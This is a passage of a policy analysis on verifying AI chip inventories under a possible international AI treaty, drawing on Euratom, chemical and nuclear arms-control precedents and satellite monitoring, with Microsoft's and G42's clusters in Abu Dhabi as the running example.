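5. **The Commission** combines the operators' reports into central accounts and sends the stock changes to the IAEA every month. This step follows an agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons, set out in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973). It now covers every EU country except France, which has its own agreement.

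The same accounting would suit chips, which are easier to count than uranium powder. An operator that starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 3,000 and scraps 500 should have 22,500. If the annual count finds 22,460, the operator has to explain the missing 40.

The Commission checks these reports through inspections. Under the Euratom Treaty, its inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need to see. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission must ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

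The IAEA checks the Commission's findings, partly through its own measurements. To avoid duplicating work, the IAEA carries out routine inspections by observing the Commission's inspectors wherever that is enough for its purposes.

An operator that breaks the rules faces four possible sanctions, in order of severity:

- a warning;
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
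- up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the member state choose together;
- the loss of some or all of its nuclear material.

The Commission can also direct the member state to end the violation, and take the state to court if it fails to do so.

### How far the comparison holds

Euratom shows that international inspectors can work from company reports without a national ministry writing the declaration. The European Commission's *New Euratom safeguards regulation* (2025) reports that a 2022 evaluation found the previous rules had worked, although technological change since 2005 had gradually made them less effective. The Commission runs the system, so this assessment is not independent. AI reporting rules would probably become outdated faster. The Commission adopted its new rules in May 2025, but the new formats for the monthly and annual reports do not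 apply until October 2028. A three-year wait would be awkward for AI clusters, since companies may install a new generation of chips in that time.

If a plant's design is especially sensitive, the IAEA can agree to examine the information on Euratom's premises instead of receiving a copy. A treaty body could read Microsoft's tenant list under similar conditions, which might address some of the company's concerns about confidentiality.

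The comparison with Euratom is weakest on legal power. Euratom's members gave common institutions regulatory, executive and judicial powers that can take effect directly in national law, so the Commission can require a report from a Belgian reactor company without waiting for Belgium to pass a law. No AI body has the power to order Microsoft to report, send inspectors into a data hall in Abu Dhabi, or obtain a court order in three days. At a minimum, the UAE would have to grant such a body these powers on Emirati soil. If the treaty also relied on American penalties, the United States would have to cooperate too, and Trump's opposition to international regulation of AI makes that unlikely soon.

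Euratom also bases the duty on where the plant is, not on the company's home country. The European Commission's regulation requires local management to fulfil the obligations if a company from outside Euratom controls an installation. A Gulf version would therefore bind Microsoft's managers in the UAE as well as G42's. This would close the gap left by a duty on American companies alone, but only the host state could give such a rule legal force throughout its territory.

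Member states also keep a role under Euratom. In the agreement with the IAEA, the states themselves accept checks on all peaceful nuclear material in their territories, under their jurisdiction or under their control anywhere. The IAEA can demand urgent action from a state as well as from Euratom. Operators must also notify their national authorities of what they send to the Commission.

An AI treaty could divide responsibility the way the rules for describing a nuclear site do. Under those rules, the operator is responsible for describing its installations correctly and completely, and the member state is responsible for buildings on the site that do not involve nuclear material. In Abu Dhabi, Microsoft could be responsible for its own data halls and the UAE for the rest of the campus. The treaty would still have to assign responsibility for clusters elsewhere in the country.

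Euratom's safeguards exclude installations and material that France has assigned to defence. Copying this rule in an AI treaty would be dangerous, because an operator could file a truthful report that left out every chip used for a military customer, and a rival state may worry about those chips most.

Under Euratom, operators' reports therefore feed into an official declaration more than they replace one, and the Commission does the work that a national authority does elsewhere. In Britain, a national regulator assesses operators' submissions so that the country can meet its international obligations, according to ONR's *Safeguards annual report 2025* (2025). The Gulf has no equivalent of the Commission. BIS comes nearest, because it has legal power over American companies and an officer in the UAE, but it is an agency of the companies' home state. If Microsoft reported through BIS, the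 treaty body would in practice receive an American declaration about Emirati territory.

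## The case for leaving the duty with states

Arms control treaties generally make states declare, even when a private company owns the plant and keeps all the records. Under that rule the UAE would declare Microsoft's clusters in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft would only supply the figures. The best reason to keep the rule is that a company can report on its own site but cannot promise that the country has no others. The remaining legal arguments are weaker than they appear, because the drafters of a new treaty could word it to avoid most of them.

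### How an American chemical plant reports

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and also covers ordinary chemical plants, since some of their products could go into weapons. Its Article VI, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, puts the duties on "each State Party" and does not mention companies. A state must open the relevant facilities to verification if they are on its territory "or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control". It must also give inspectors access and file a first declaration within 30 days of joining and another every year.

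Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes but can also easily be turned into mustard gas. A 1998 act of Congress and the Commerce Department's rules would require a Texas company that makes 40 tonnes of it a year to send, by the end of February, its figures for the past year to BIS, which also licenses chip exports. BIS combines the figures with those from other American plants. The State Department then sends the American declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body in The Hague, which must receive it within 90 days of the end of the year. If the OPCW decided to inspect the Texas plant, it would notify the US government at least 48 hours before its inspectors arrived, and American officials would accompany them. If the company refused entry, the government could seek a search warrant.

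The company supplies the facts, and the United States is accountable for them. A country with suspicions about the plant asks the United States, which must reply within ten days. If the company reported 40 tonnes but made 400, the United States has filed a false declaration, and American law determines how it then punishes the company.

The government also adds information that no single company could calculate. For chemicals of this kind, the declaration must include national totals for production and for trade with each partner country. The OPCW can use these totals to compare two countries' accounts of the same trade. If the United States reports exporting 500 tonnes to Germany and Germany reports importing 300, at least one of them needs to explain its figure. An AI treaty could require the same totals for chips, and the Emirati customs service is better placed to supply them than Microsoft.

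Some governments also check the companies' figures. India's chemical weapons bill, as explained on Indian Kanoon, would make a National Authority responsible for checking declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, and would require the people and firms concerned to register. An authority that did this properly would do more than pass on the companies' figures.

### The same plant in Abu Dhabi

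If the Texas company built its plant in Abu Dhabi instead, the UAE would have to declare it. The UAE has been a party to the convention since 2000, and the plant would be on its territory. American ownership would make no difference. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that a state's duties cover everything relevant in the places it controls, "regardless of who owns or possesses the objects".

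The drafters tied the duty to places because they could not agree on what it meant for a state to control an object. One case they could not resolve was a chemical agent made by a company located in one state and partly owned by another. The Gulf's AI companies would raise the same problem. A state-owned firm has held part of Khazna, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42. It is much easier to establish which country a building is in than which state controls a company. If a treaty made the duty depend on control of the company, lawyers could argue about G42 for years, and the answer might change if G42 became American.

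The rule has an exception for military and government facilities abroad, which count as places under the control of the state that runs them. If the US Air Force ran a cluster inside Al Dhafra Air Base, the United States would have to declare it, and the UAE might have to as well, because the base is on Emirati territory. Microsoft's data halls are commercial property, so the exception would not cover them.

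The UAE also could not offer its security arrangements with Washington in place of a declaration. When states destroy old chemical weapons factories, the convention lets the OPCW reduce its own checks if those states already verify the work among themselves. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, they must still declare the factories in full. Under a similar AI rule, G42's reports to the US government might mean it avoids an inspection, but the UAE would still have to declare the cluster.

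### Nuclear reports, and what they missed in Iraq

Nuclear safeguards divide the work in much the same way. Under the standard agreement between the IAEA and a state without nuclear weapons, each facility's operator keeps the records. The state runs a national accounting system and sends the IAEA reports, including monthly ones on changes in stock. Inspectors compare the reports with the operator's books and with the material itself. Euratom is unusual in that a regional body takes the state's place.

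The UAE already reports to the IAEA as a state on its nuclear power station at Barakah. The operator keeps the nuclear material accounts, and the Emirati nuclear regulator reports to the agency. The duty did not move to South Korea when Korea Electric Power Corporation took an 18 percent stake in the operating company. The UAE could probably learn to compile an AI declaration too, although it had plenty of time to prepare for the nuclear one. It founded the regulator in 2009, eleven years before the first reactor started.

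Accurate reports about known sites can reveal little about a country as a whole, as Iraq showed. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and during the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found all the nuclear material it had declared there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq had one enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and was building another at Ash Sharqat. Iraqi scientists had also done undeclared work at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover.

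In practice, the IAEA had checked only what Iraq declared, although it had the right to request special inspections elsewhere. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more access to look for undeclared material.

The state filed Iraq's incomplete declarations, so the case does not show that states are more honest than companies. But because the state owed those declarations, the IAEA's board could find in July 1991 that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement by concealing the programme, without having to prove that Iraq had built a bomb. If only the manager of the Tuwaitha reactors had owed the IAEA a report, he could have filed a truthful one every month while others built the hidden plant at Tarmiya.

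### Whether a company can break a treaty

Only states would be parties to an AI treaty of the usual kind, so Microsoft could not breach it. If Microsoft filed a false report, China would have no claim against the company under the treaty and would depend on an American or Emirati prosecutor choosing to bring a case.

Treaties generally bind states rather than companies, but drafters have ways around this. Euratom imposes duties on companies directly. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 instead makes states responsible for their companies, so the United States answers for what American firms do in orbit. An AI treaty could likewise make the United States answer for American clusters abroad. The comparison is imperfect because no state owns territory in space, while a cluster in Abu Dhabi has a host state with its own laws and police. Some state must therefore be answerable for Microsoft's report,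 but the legal argument doesn't settle which state, or who should write the report.

### Who lets the inspectors in

Inspectors from a treaty body need visas, legal immunity and permission to do official work in the country. Microsoft can let them into the data hall, but it cannot grant any of these.

But the state that admits inspectors does not have to be the state that makes the declaration. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of missiles, including American ones based in Western Europe. The United States declared those missiles, and the host countries, which were not parties to the treaty, agreed separately to admit Soviet inspectors. Similarly, the United States could declare Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi, while the UAE only admitted the inspectors. The main difference is that the US government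 owned the missiles and knew where they were, whereas it would have to ask Microsoft about the chips.

Taiwan is a looser precedent. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the IAEA and the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, and suggests a similar arrangement for Taiwan under that treaty. Inspectors would need the UAE's cooperation under any of these arrangements, but the UAE would not have to write the declaration.

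### Who answers for a false report

Suppose Microsoft reports 20,000 chips at a data center in the UAE and inspectors count 23,000. If the UAE had declared the 20,000, it would be in the wrong. If Microsoft had instead reported directly to the treaty body, the UAE could say it never made a statement, and the United States could say the data center is not on its territory.

A treaty could close this gap with one sentence providing that each state adopts as its own declaration any report an operator files about a cluster on its territory. General international law already allows for this. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote in its 2001 articles on state responsibility that private conduct counts as a state's own to the extent that the state acknowledges and adopts it. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1980, when it held that Iran's leaders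 had turned the militants' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran into an act of the Iranian state by approving it. In shipping, governments routinely let private classification societies survey ships and issue safety certificates on their behalf, but the government whose flag a ship flies remains responsible.

Adoption would solve the problem of authorship, but it is hard to see why the UAE would accept it. In the example above, the UAE would be in breach by 3,000 chips because of a figure that no Emirati official had seen. Its officials would reasonably ask to read Microsoft's reports before they took effect, and perhaps to audit them. The UAE would then be making a declaration with Microsoft's numbers, which is the "feed" arrangement. Microsoft would also be unable to withhold its list of tenants from the Emirati government.

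The drafters could soften this by giving operators 30 days to correct honest mistakes before an error counted as a breach. They could also divide the report so that the UAE adopted the chip count, which it can check by sending an inspector, and the United States adopted the tenant list.

Another option is to make both states answer for the whole report. The Chemical Weapons Convention does something similar for chemical weapons that one state abandoned on another's territory. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, both states have a full duty to destroy them, and neither state's refusal reduces the other's duty. But under the convention, the state that left the weapons provides the money and technical help, and the host has to cooperate. For Microsoft's clusters, the United States could be required to obtain accurate records from the company, while the UAE gave access to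 the site. China could then hold either government responsible for the whole report.

### Who can say that nothing is missing

Adopting company reports does not help with clusters that nobody reports. Even if the UAE adopted accurate reports on ten clusters, the treaty body would still have no statement that the country had no others. Microsoft cannot make that statement because it has no right to search the buildings of G42, or of companies it doesn't know about.

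Company reports would add up to a full list only if every operator had to file and all of them obeyed. The treaty body needs the list mainly to catch those who do not obey, so somebody has to find the firms, compel them to file and punish the ones that refuse. In the UAE, only the state can license every data center, question importers and send the police. American law would not cover an Emirati or Chinese operator with no American chips or business.

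Companies that sell chips could help more than companies that run them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their supply chain rather than relying on detecting secret data centers, partly because so few firms make the chips. If Nvidia's records showed 50,000 chips going to the UAE and operators reported 40,000, the treaty body would know, without relying on the Emirati government, that 10,000 were unaccounted for. However, sales records do not track chips that smugglers resell, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

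A more serious objection is that the UAE might not know either, or might lie as Iraq did. The signed list could therefore be false, but signing it would make the UAE responsible for finding out and answerable for any omission.

The value of the UAE's promise depends on the size of cluster the treaty covers. A government can hardly overlook 25,000 chips on its own electricity grid, but foreign intelligence services would probably find a site that large anyway. Outsiders need the government's word most for small clusters, which are also the ones the government is most likely to be wrong about. Even an honest ministry could miss a few servers in a rented office.

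The part of the declaration that only the state can provide could therefore be short. The UAE might let the operators report all the figures and sign only a list of clusters, with a statement that it has looked for others above the threshold and that none exist. Neither Microsoft nor the US government could truthfully sign that statement without searching a country it doesn't govern.

### What the MIRI draft requires

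The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues in November 2025 leaves the duty with states. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which its drafters expect would cause human extinction. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and describe their numbers as guesses, but the draft is useful here because it specifies who reports what.

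Each party would have to register every group of chips within its jurisdiction that has more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Five to seven GB300s would exceed that threshold, depending on the method of conversion, and Nvidia sells them in racks of 72. Microsoft's 2025 licences cover the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100s, which is more than a thousand times the threshold. Almost every commercial AI cluster in the Gulf would therefore need to be registered.

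The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, how they connect, and serial numbers where available. It would not require the names of the owner, the operator or the tenants. A party would have 120 days to submit it and would update it at least every 90 days. States would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the treaty body would have to approve the move. For international moves, the sending and receiving governments would both coordinate with the treaty body, so tracking chips across borders would not depend on a company-wide report.

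Companies would supply much of the information, but the state would be responsible for the resulting chip count. An appendix to the draft would require every organisation or person with a cluster above the threshold to report it to the domestic authorities, who would compare the reports with chipmakers' sales records. Foreign inspectors would take part in the checks, because a government might be hiding clusters of its own.

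Under the treaty text, states have 120 days to find and register all their clusters, but according to the appendix, the search for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents could take up to two years. An honest government could therefore submit its register on time knowing that it was probably incomplete. The UAE would want the treaty to distinguish clusters it had hidden from those it had not yet found.

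Operators have a more direct role in verifying workloads. The draft lists an operator's declaration of what its chips are doing as one possible method of verification, alongside resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and monitoring features built into chips. The treaty body could arrange for declared jobs to be rerun to check whether the results match. The draft treats the operator's declaration as evidence to test, not as a replacement for the state's register.

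Large training runs have a stricter rule. Before anyone starts a run of more than 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could complete in about a week, the party with jurisdiction must report it, along with all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve it in writing. If OpenAI planned a run in Abu Dhabi, it is unclear which government would have to report it. The draft's definitions do not include "jurisdiction", and both the UAE, which hosts the chips, and the United States, where OpenAI is based, could claim it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's wording about territory would give a clearer answer, but the Emirati government would then handle OpenAI's code.

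The host's role is clearer in inspections of suspected sites. Once the United States and China, the first members of the treaty's governing council, had agreed on an inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. The draft also allows parties to sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort if they have credible evidence of a serious violation. An attack on a cluster in Abu Dhabi would hit Emirati territory no matter who had signed the report, so the UAE has a strong reason to want control over its contents.

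A company would have much less control over who read its report. The treaty body would have to pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments, without filtering or withholding anything. Microsoft's chip inventory would go from the company to an Emirati authority, then to the treaty body, and then in full to Beijing.

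## Why a rival state might trust neither

Suppose Beijing receives an inventory, signed by Microsoft, that lists 20,000 chips in the company's data hall in Abu Dhabi. To a Chinese official, the signature may add very little to the American government's word, because Washington regulates Microsoft, buys from it, can order it to keep secrets, and would gain from an undercount. The official would also have reasons to doubt the UAE.

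### Microsoft's ties to Washington

The chips are in Abu Dhabi because BIS permits it. Microsoft is exempt from needing a licence only because it is on BIS's list of approved recipients, and BIS could remove it. A BIS rule of November 2026 kept this exemption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The same rule restricts data centers anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of the export-control rating, or about 2,400 A100s or 200 GB300s. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of how a data center checks who owns its customers, and to treat missing answers as a warning sign. The staff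 who would compile Microsoft's tenant list for the treaty body may therefore already be screening tenants to limit China's access.

China would also be negotiating with a department that helped write the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury wrote it with the National Security Council, and the Treasury Secretary leads the American side of the AI dialogue.

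American agencies are important customers too. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for cloud work worth up to $9 billion, and in 2025 it gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. These contracts don't show that any military work runs in Abu Dhabi, but if classified military work did run there, Microsoft could not lawfully tell China about it.

Microsoft has kept a government secret before. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in June 2013 showed that the National Security Agency had been collecting customers' communications from Microsoft since 2007, under a programme called PRISM. Microsoft said it had only obeyed legal orders, and the law limited what it could say about them. A Chinese official would probably see this as a relevant precedent, even though PRISM concerned customers' data rather than chips.

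The US government would also benefit from some false reports. If a treaty limited American computing and Microsoft reported 20,000 chips in a hall that held 25,000, American developers could use the other 5,000 without counting them toward the limit. The prosecutors responsible for charging Microsoft's executives would work for the same government that benefited from the false report.

An Emirati declaration might not reassure China much more, because a government that needs American chips has a reason not to contradict an American company's figures. According to The Decoder, the US government made G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms in 2024 so that G42 could keep buying Nvidia chips and secure Microsoft's investment. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and new licence requirements (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote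 Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

### Beijing's questions to Nvidia

China has already had to decide whether to believe an American company's assurances about its chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that the company sells in China. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely, and it demanded an explanation and supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025).

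The regulator gave two reasons, which TRT World (2025) quotes: American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The first reason probably referred to a bill Senator Tom Cotton had introduced that May, which, according to CGTN (2025), would require location checks for chips under export restrictions. The regulator's statement did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

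Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. But by 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using H20s, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Security was probably not Beijing's only motive. In January 2026 Chinese customs told Nvidia that its more powerful H200 chips could not enter the country. Later that month the authorities suggested that companies could buy them but should prioritize local hardware, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Chinese companies also rent a lot of American hardware abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's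 AI computing by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. These companies evidently trust Nvidia's chips enough for commercial work, although a government may reasonably be more cautious about its own work.

The dispute concerned chips inside China, so it is only indirect evidence of how Beijing would read a report from Abu Dhabi. But it does suggest a problem with using a chip attestation, a signed message from the chip itself, to back up such a report. The attestation could help confirm that the chip was in Abu Dhabi, but China would have to trust the American company that designed the chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into chips.

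Beijing also objects to the kind of law that is supposed to keep operators honest. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's usual complaint when the United States applies its laws abroad. Prosecuting a Microsoft executive over a false report from Abu Dhabi would also apply American law abroad, though China might welcome it in this case.

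### Would Washington trust ByteDance?

Reversing the roles is one way to judge whether China's doubts are reasonable. If ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, said in a signed report that it used 36,000 chips in Malaysia only to recommend videos, the United States would have to decide whether to believe it.

ByteDance did plan to use a Malaysian cluster of that size, with 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. In March 2026, Nvidia said the plan was legal, and BIS did not object, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The operator, Aolani Cloud, said it followed all export rules and that ByteDance would be one of many customers. But Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware, while ByteDance planned to put in $2.5 billion, according to Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest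 AI chips*. ByteDance would therefore account for far more than the rest of Aolani's business, at least at first.

Eight months later, Washington changed the rules. If ByteDance used the whole cluster, its computing would be about a hundred times the new threshold. Data centers that already supply Chinese companies with computing above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster reports. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those social media companies use, so the need for a licence could depend on what ByteDance said it was running. BIS seems unlikely to accept ByteDance's word for this.

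American officials have been open about their distrust. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls under President Biden, said Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips was "something we were consistently concerned about", according to Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the new rule by saying the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

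There is some evidence that a tenant's name can mislead. Mint describes a Chinese AI developer that rented about 300 servers in Malaysia. Its engineers brought training data there in March 2025 on hard drives in their suitcases. The developer had first worked through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors tightened their audits, the data center asked it to use a Malaysian entity instead, which the companies thought might attract less scrutiny. An operator could have truthfully listed a Malaysian tenant without revealing that the user was Chinese.

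When American officials suspect a company, they look for evidence from other sources. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. The United States suspects it of diverting chips to China. The department later asked Nvidia for records and inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A criminal investigation is under way.

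Washington is more relaxed about American companies in the same places. Under the November rule, Microsoft can receive chips in Malaysia without the new country licence, provided that whoever ships or transfers them files reports. Alibaba, which has six data centers in Malaysia according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, gets no such exemption. China could also judge companies by where they are headquartered, and treat reports from American ones with more suspicion than reports from others.

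During the dispute over TikTok, ByteDance proposed an agreement under which Oracle, an American company, would store American users' data and inspect the app's code. American officials rejected it, partly because they did not trust ByteDance to comply and doubted that they could detect violations. Oracle is also one of the planned operators of Stargate UAE. If its involvement could not persuade American officials to trust ByteDance, its signature alone is unlikely to persuade Chinese officials to trust a report about OpenAI.

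### Why a company may be easier to catch

A company like Microsoft could be caught in more ways than a government ministry. If it hid 5,000 chips, its purchasing staff, technicians and accountants would have to keep quiet, and some of them would be foreign citizens with no loyalty to the American government. Investors could sue if the company had misled them, and foreign customers might leave. A ministry could give the same task to a few officials with security clearances. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but warn that the results would depend on how many people were involved in a violation and how loyal they were.

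American companies can also resist their government in public. In 2016 Microsoft sued the Justice Department over orders that stopped it from telling customers when investigators had searched their data. ByteDance seems unlikely to bring a similar case in China. An American negotiator could fairly say that this makes the comparison between the two companies imperfect.

But exposure can come too late, because a developer can complete a large training run in months. PRISM had been running for almost six years when an insider revealed it, and he worked for an intelligence contractor rather than Microsoft.

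### Why Russia's missile data was useful

The United States has relied on data from Russia, which had much stronger reasons to lie than Microsoft does. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Each government supplied the figures for its own forces.

The treaty made the figures specific enough to check.

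1. **Data exchange.** Every six months, each side gave the other detailed data on its missiles, launchers and bombers, including where they were. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identification number.
2. **Notifications.** Each side told the other about changes, such as when a missile moved to another base. They exchanged more than 25,000 of these messages.
3. **Inspections.** Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At ten of these, inspectors could visit a base with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted.

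The inspectors' choice mattered because Russia could not know in advance which missile they would pick. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than Russia had declared, inspectors picking ten at random would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one of them, and about a 96 percent chance after 30 picks. The inspectors could therefore check only a small share of the missiles and still make large-scale cheating risky.

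The importance of these inspections became clear when they stopped. The United States and Russia paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Russia was still supplying data, and that September it declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. But the United States could no longer test the data, and in January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the following month.

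Undeclared chips would be harder to find than undeclared missiles, because missile silos and submarine bases are visible to satellites. That visibility helped the United States look for weapons that Russia had not declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that if smaller clusters become enough to break an agreement, finding hidden chips will become unmanageable before monitoring declared ones does.

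China could still use a report on a declared cluster, though, even if it distrusted the company that wrote it. If Microsoft listed the serial number and rack of each chip in Abu Dhabi, and Chinese inspectors could choose which racks to open, Microsoft would risk being caught if it gave a false count. The inspectors could test the list just as easily if the UAE had signed it. If they could not enter the building, China would have little reason to rely on the list, whoever signed it.

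## How chip counts could be checked

A chip count can be too high or too low. If Microsoft lists 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi and some are missing, somebody may be using them at a secret site. If the building holds 105,000, the 5,000 unlisted chips are not counted toward the treaty's limit. Under a cap on computing, leaving chips off the list is the more likely way to cheat. It is also harder to catch, because an inspector with the 100,000 listed serial numbers has none for the other 5,000 chips.

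Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go only to such sites, and finding undeclared chips. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to monitored sites. An operator's report also helps mainly at those sites.

### What the operator's records cover

Microsoft should be able to say where each of its chips is. Its asset register would normally list each chip's serial number, model and rack position. Racks of the same design hold the same number of chips, so some errors would be obvious. For example, the Chinese computer maker Lenovo sells a GB300 rack with 18 trays of four chips each, so 100,000 chips would fill 25,000 trays in about 1,389 racks.

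A register needs rules about what to count, even if companies report honestly. Lenovo recommends that customers who want repairs by the next working day keep spare trays on site, equal to 2 percent of their order. For an order of 100,000 chips, that would be 500 spare trays holding another 2,000 chips. These chips would be idle and unpowered, but a technician could install them. If the treaty did not say whether spares counted, Microsoft and an inspector could both count honestly and still differ by 2,000 chips.

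Microsoft may also know little about other companies' chips in the same building. Khazna, which houses some of Microsoft's computing, could rent the hall next door to someone else, and Microsoft's staff might have no right to enter it.

A list of data centers can hide this problem. *Data Centers*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats nearby buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Two halls run by Khazna could therefore appear as one entry, even if Microsoft could count the chips in only one of them. An operator's report would need to state which rooms it covers, and somebody else would have to account for the rest.

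### Satellite and thermal images

China could photograph Microsoft's site from orbit without asking Microsoft, the UAE or the United States. Large data centers are visible mainly because of their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the massive chillers that keep the hardware from overheating are hard to hide.

An image of a data center shows its chillers but not its chips, so an analyst has to estimate how much heat the chillers can remove, convert that into electrical power, and then guess which chips are using the power. That guess can introduce a large error. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Each megawatt would then support about 2.7 times as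 much computing as it does now, so an analyst who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could misjudge the site's computing capacity by that factor.

Analysts can narrow the range with other documents. For one Meta site, Epoch combined images of the cooling equipment with land-use maps and permits for gas turbines, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. For a site in Abu Dhabi, analysts might need similar records from the Emirati authorities.

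China and the United States would also need to agree on a method for counting chips from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. If the two countries got different counts from the same image, a treaty body would need a published procedure to find out why.

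Thermal images can help show whether equipment is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's satellites can detect when a data center starts operating and which of its buildings are drawing power. SatVu sells these images, so it has an interest in the claim, but the principle is sound because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. Such images could help establish whether the first phase of Stargate UAE is running. They would be much less useful for telling 100,000 chips from 105,000, since the heat would differ by only about 5 percent.

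Small sites are harder to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test of software by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size of site with the ratings that Scher and colleagues give satellite and aerial images for international verification.

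| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Rating of satellite and aerial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small | Very useful |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | about 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | No use listed |

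The 10-megawatt line comes from a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. Newer chips also make the line less reassuring. Ten megawatts can run about 5,100 GB300s, which together are as fast as about 13,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a site that stays just below the line could become more powerful with every upgrade.

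### What the electricity meter can show

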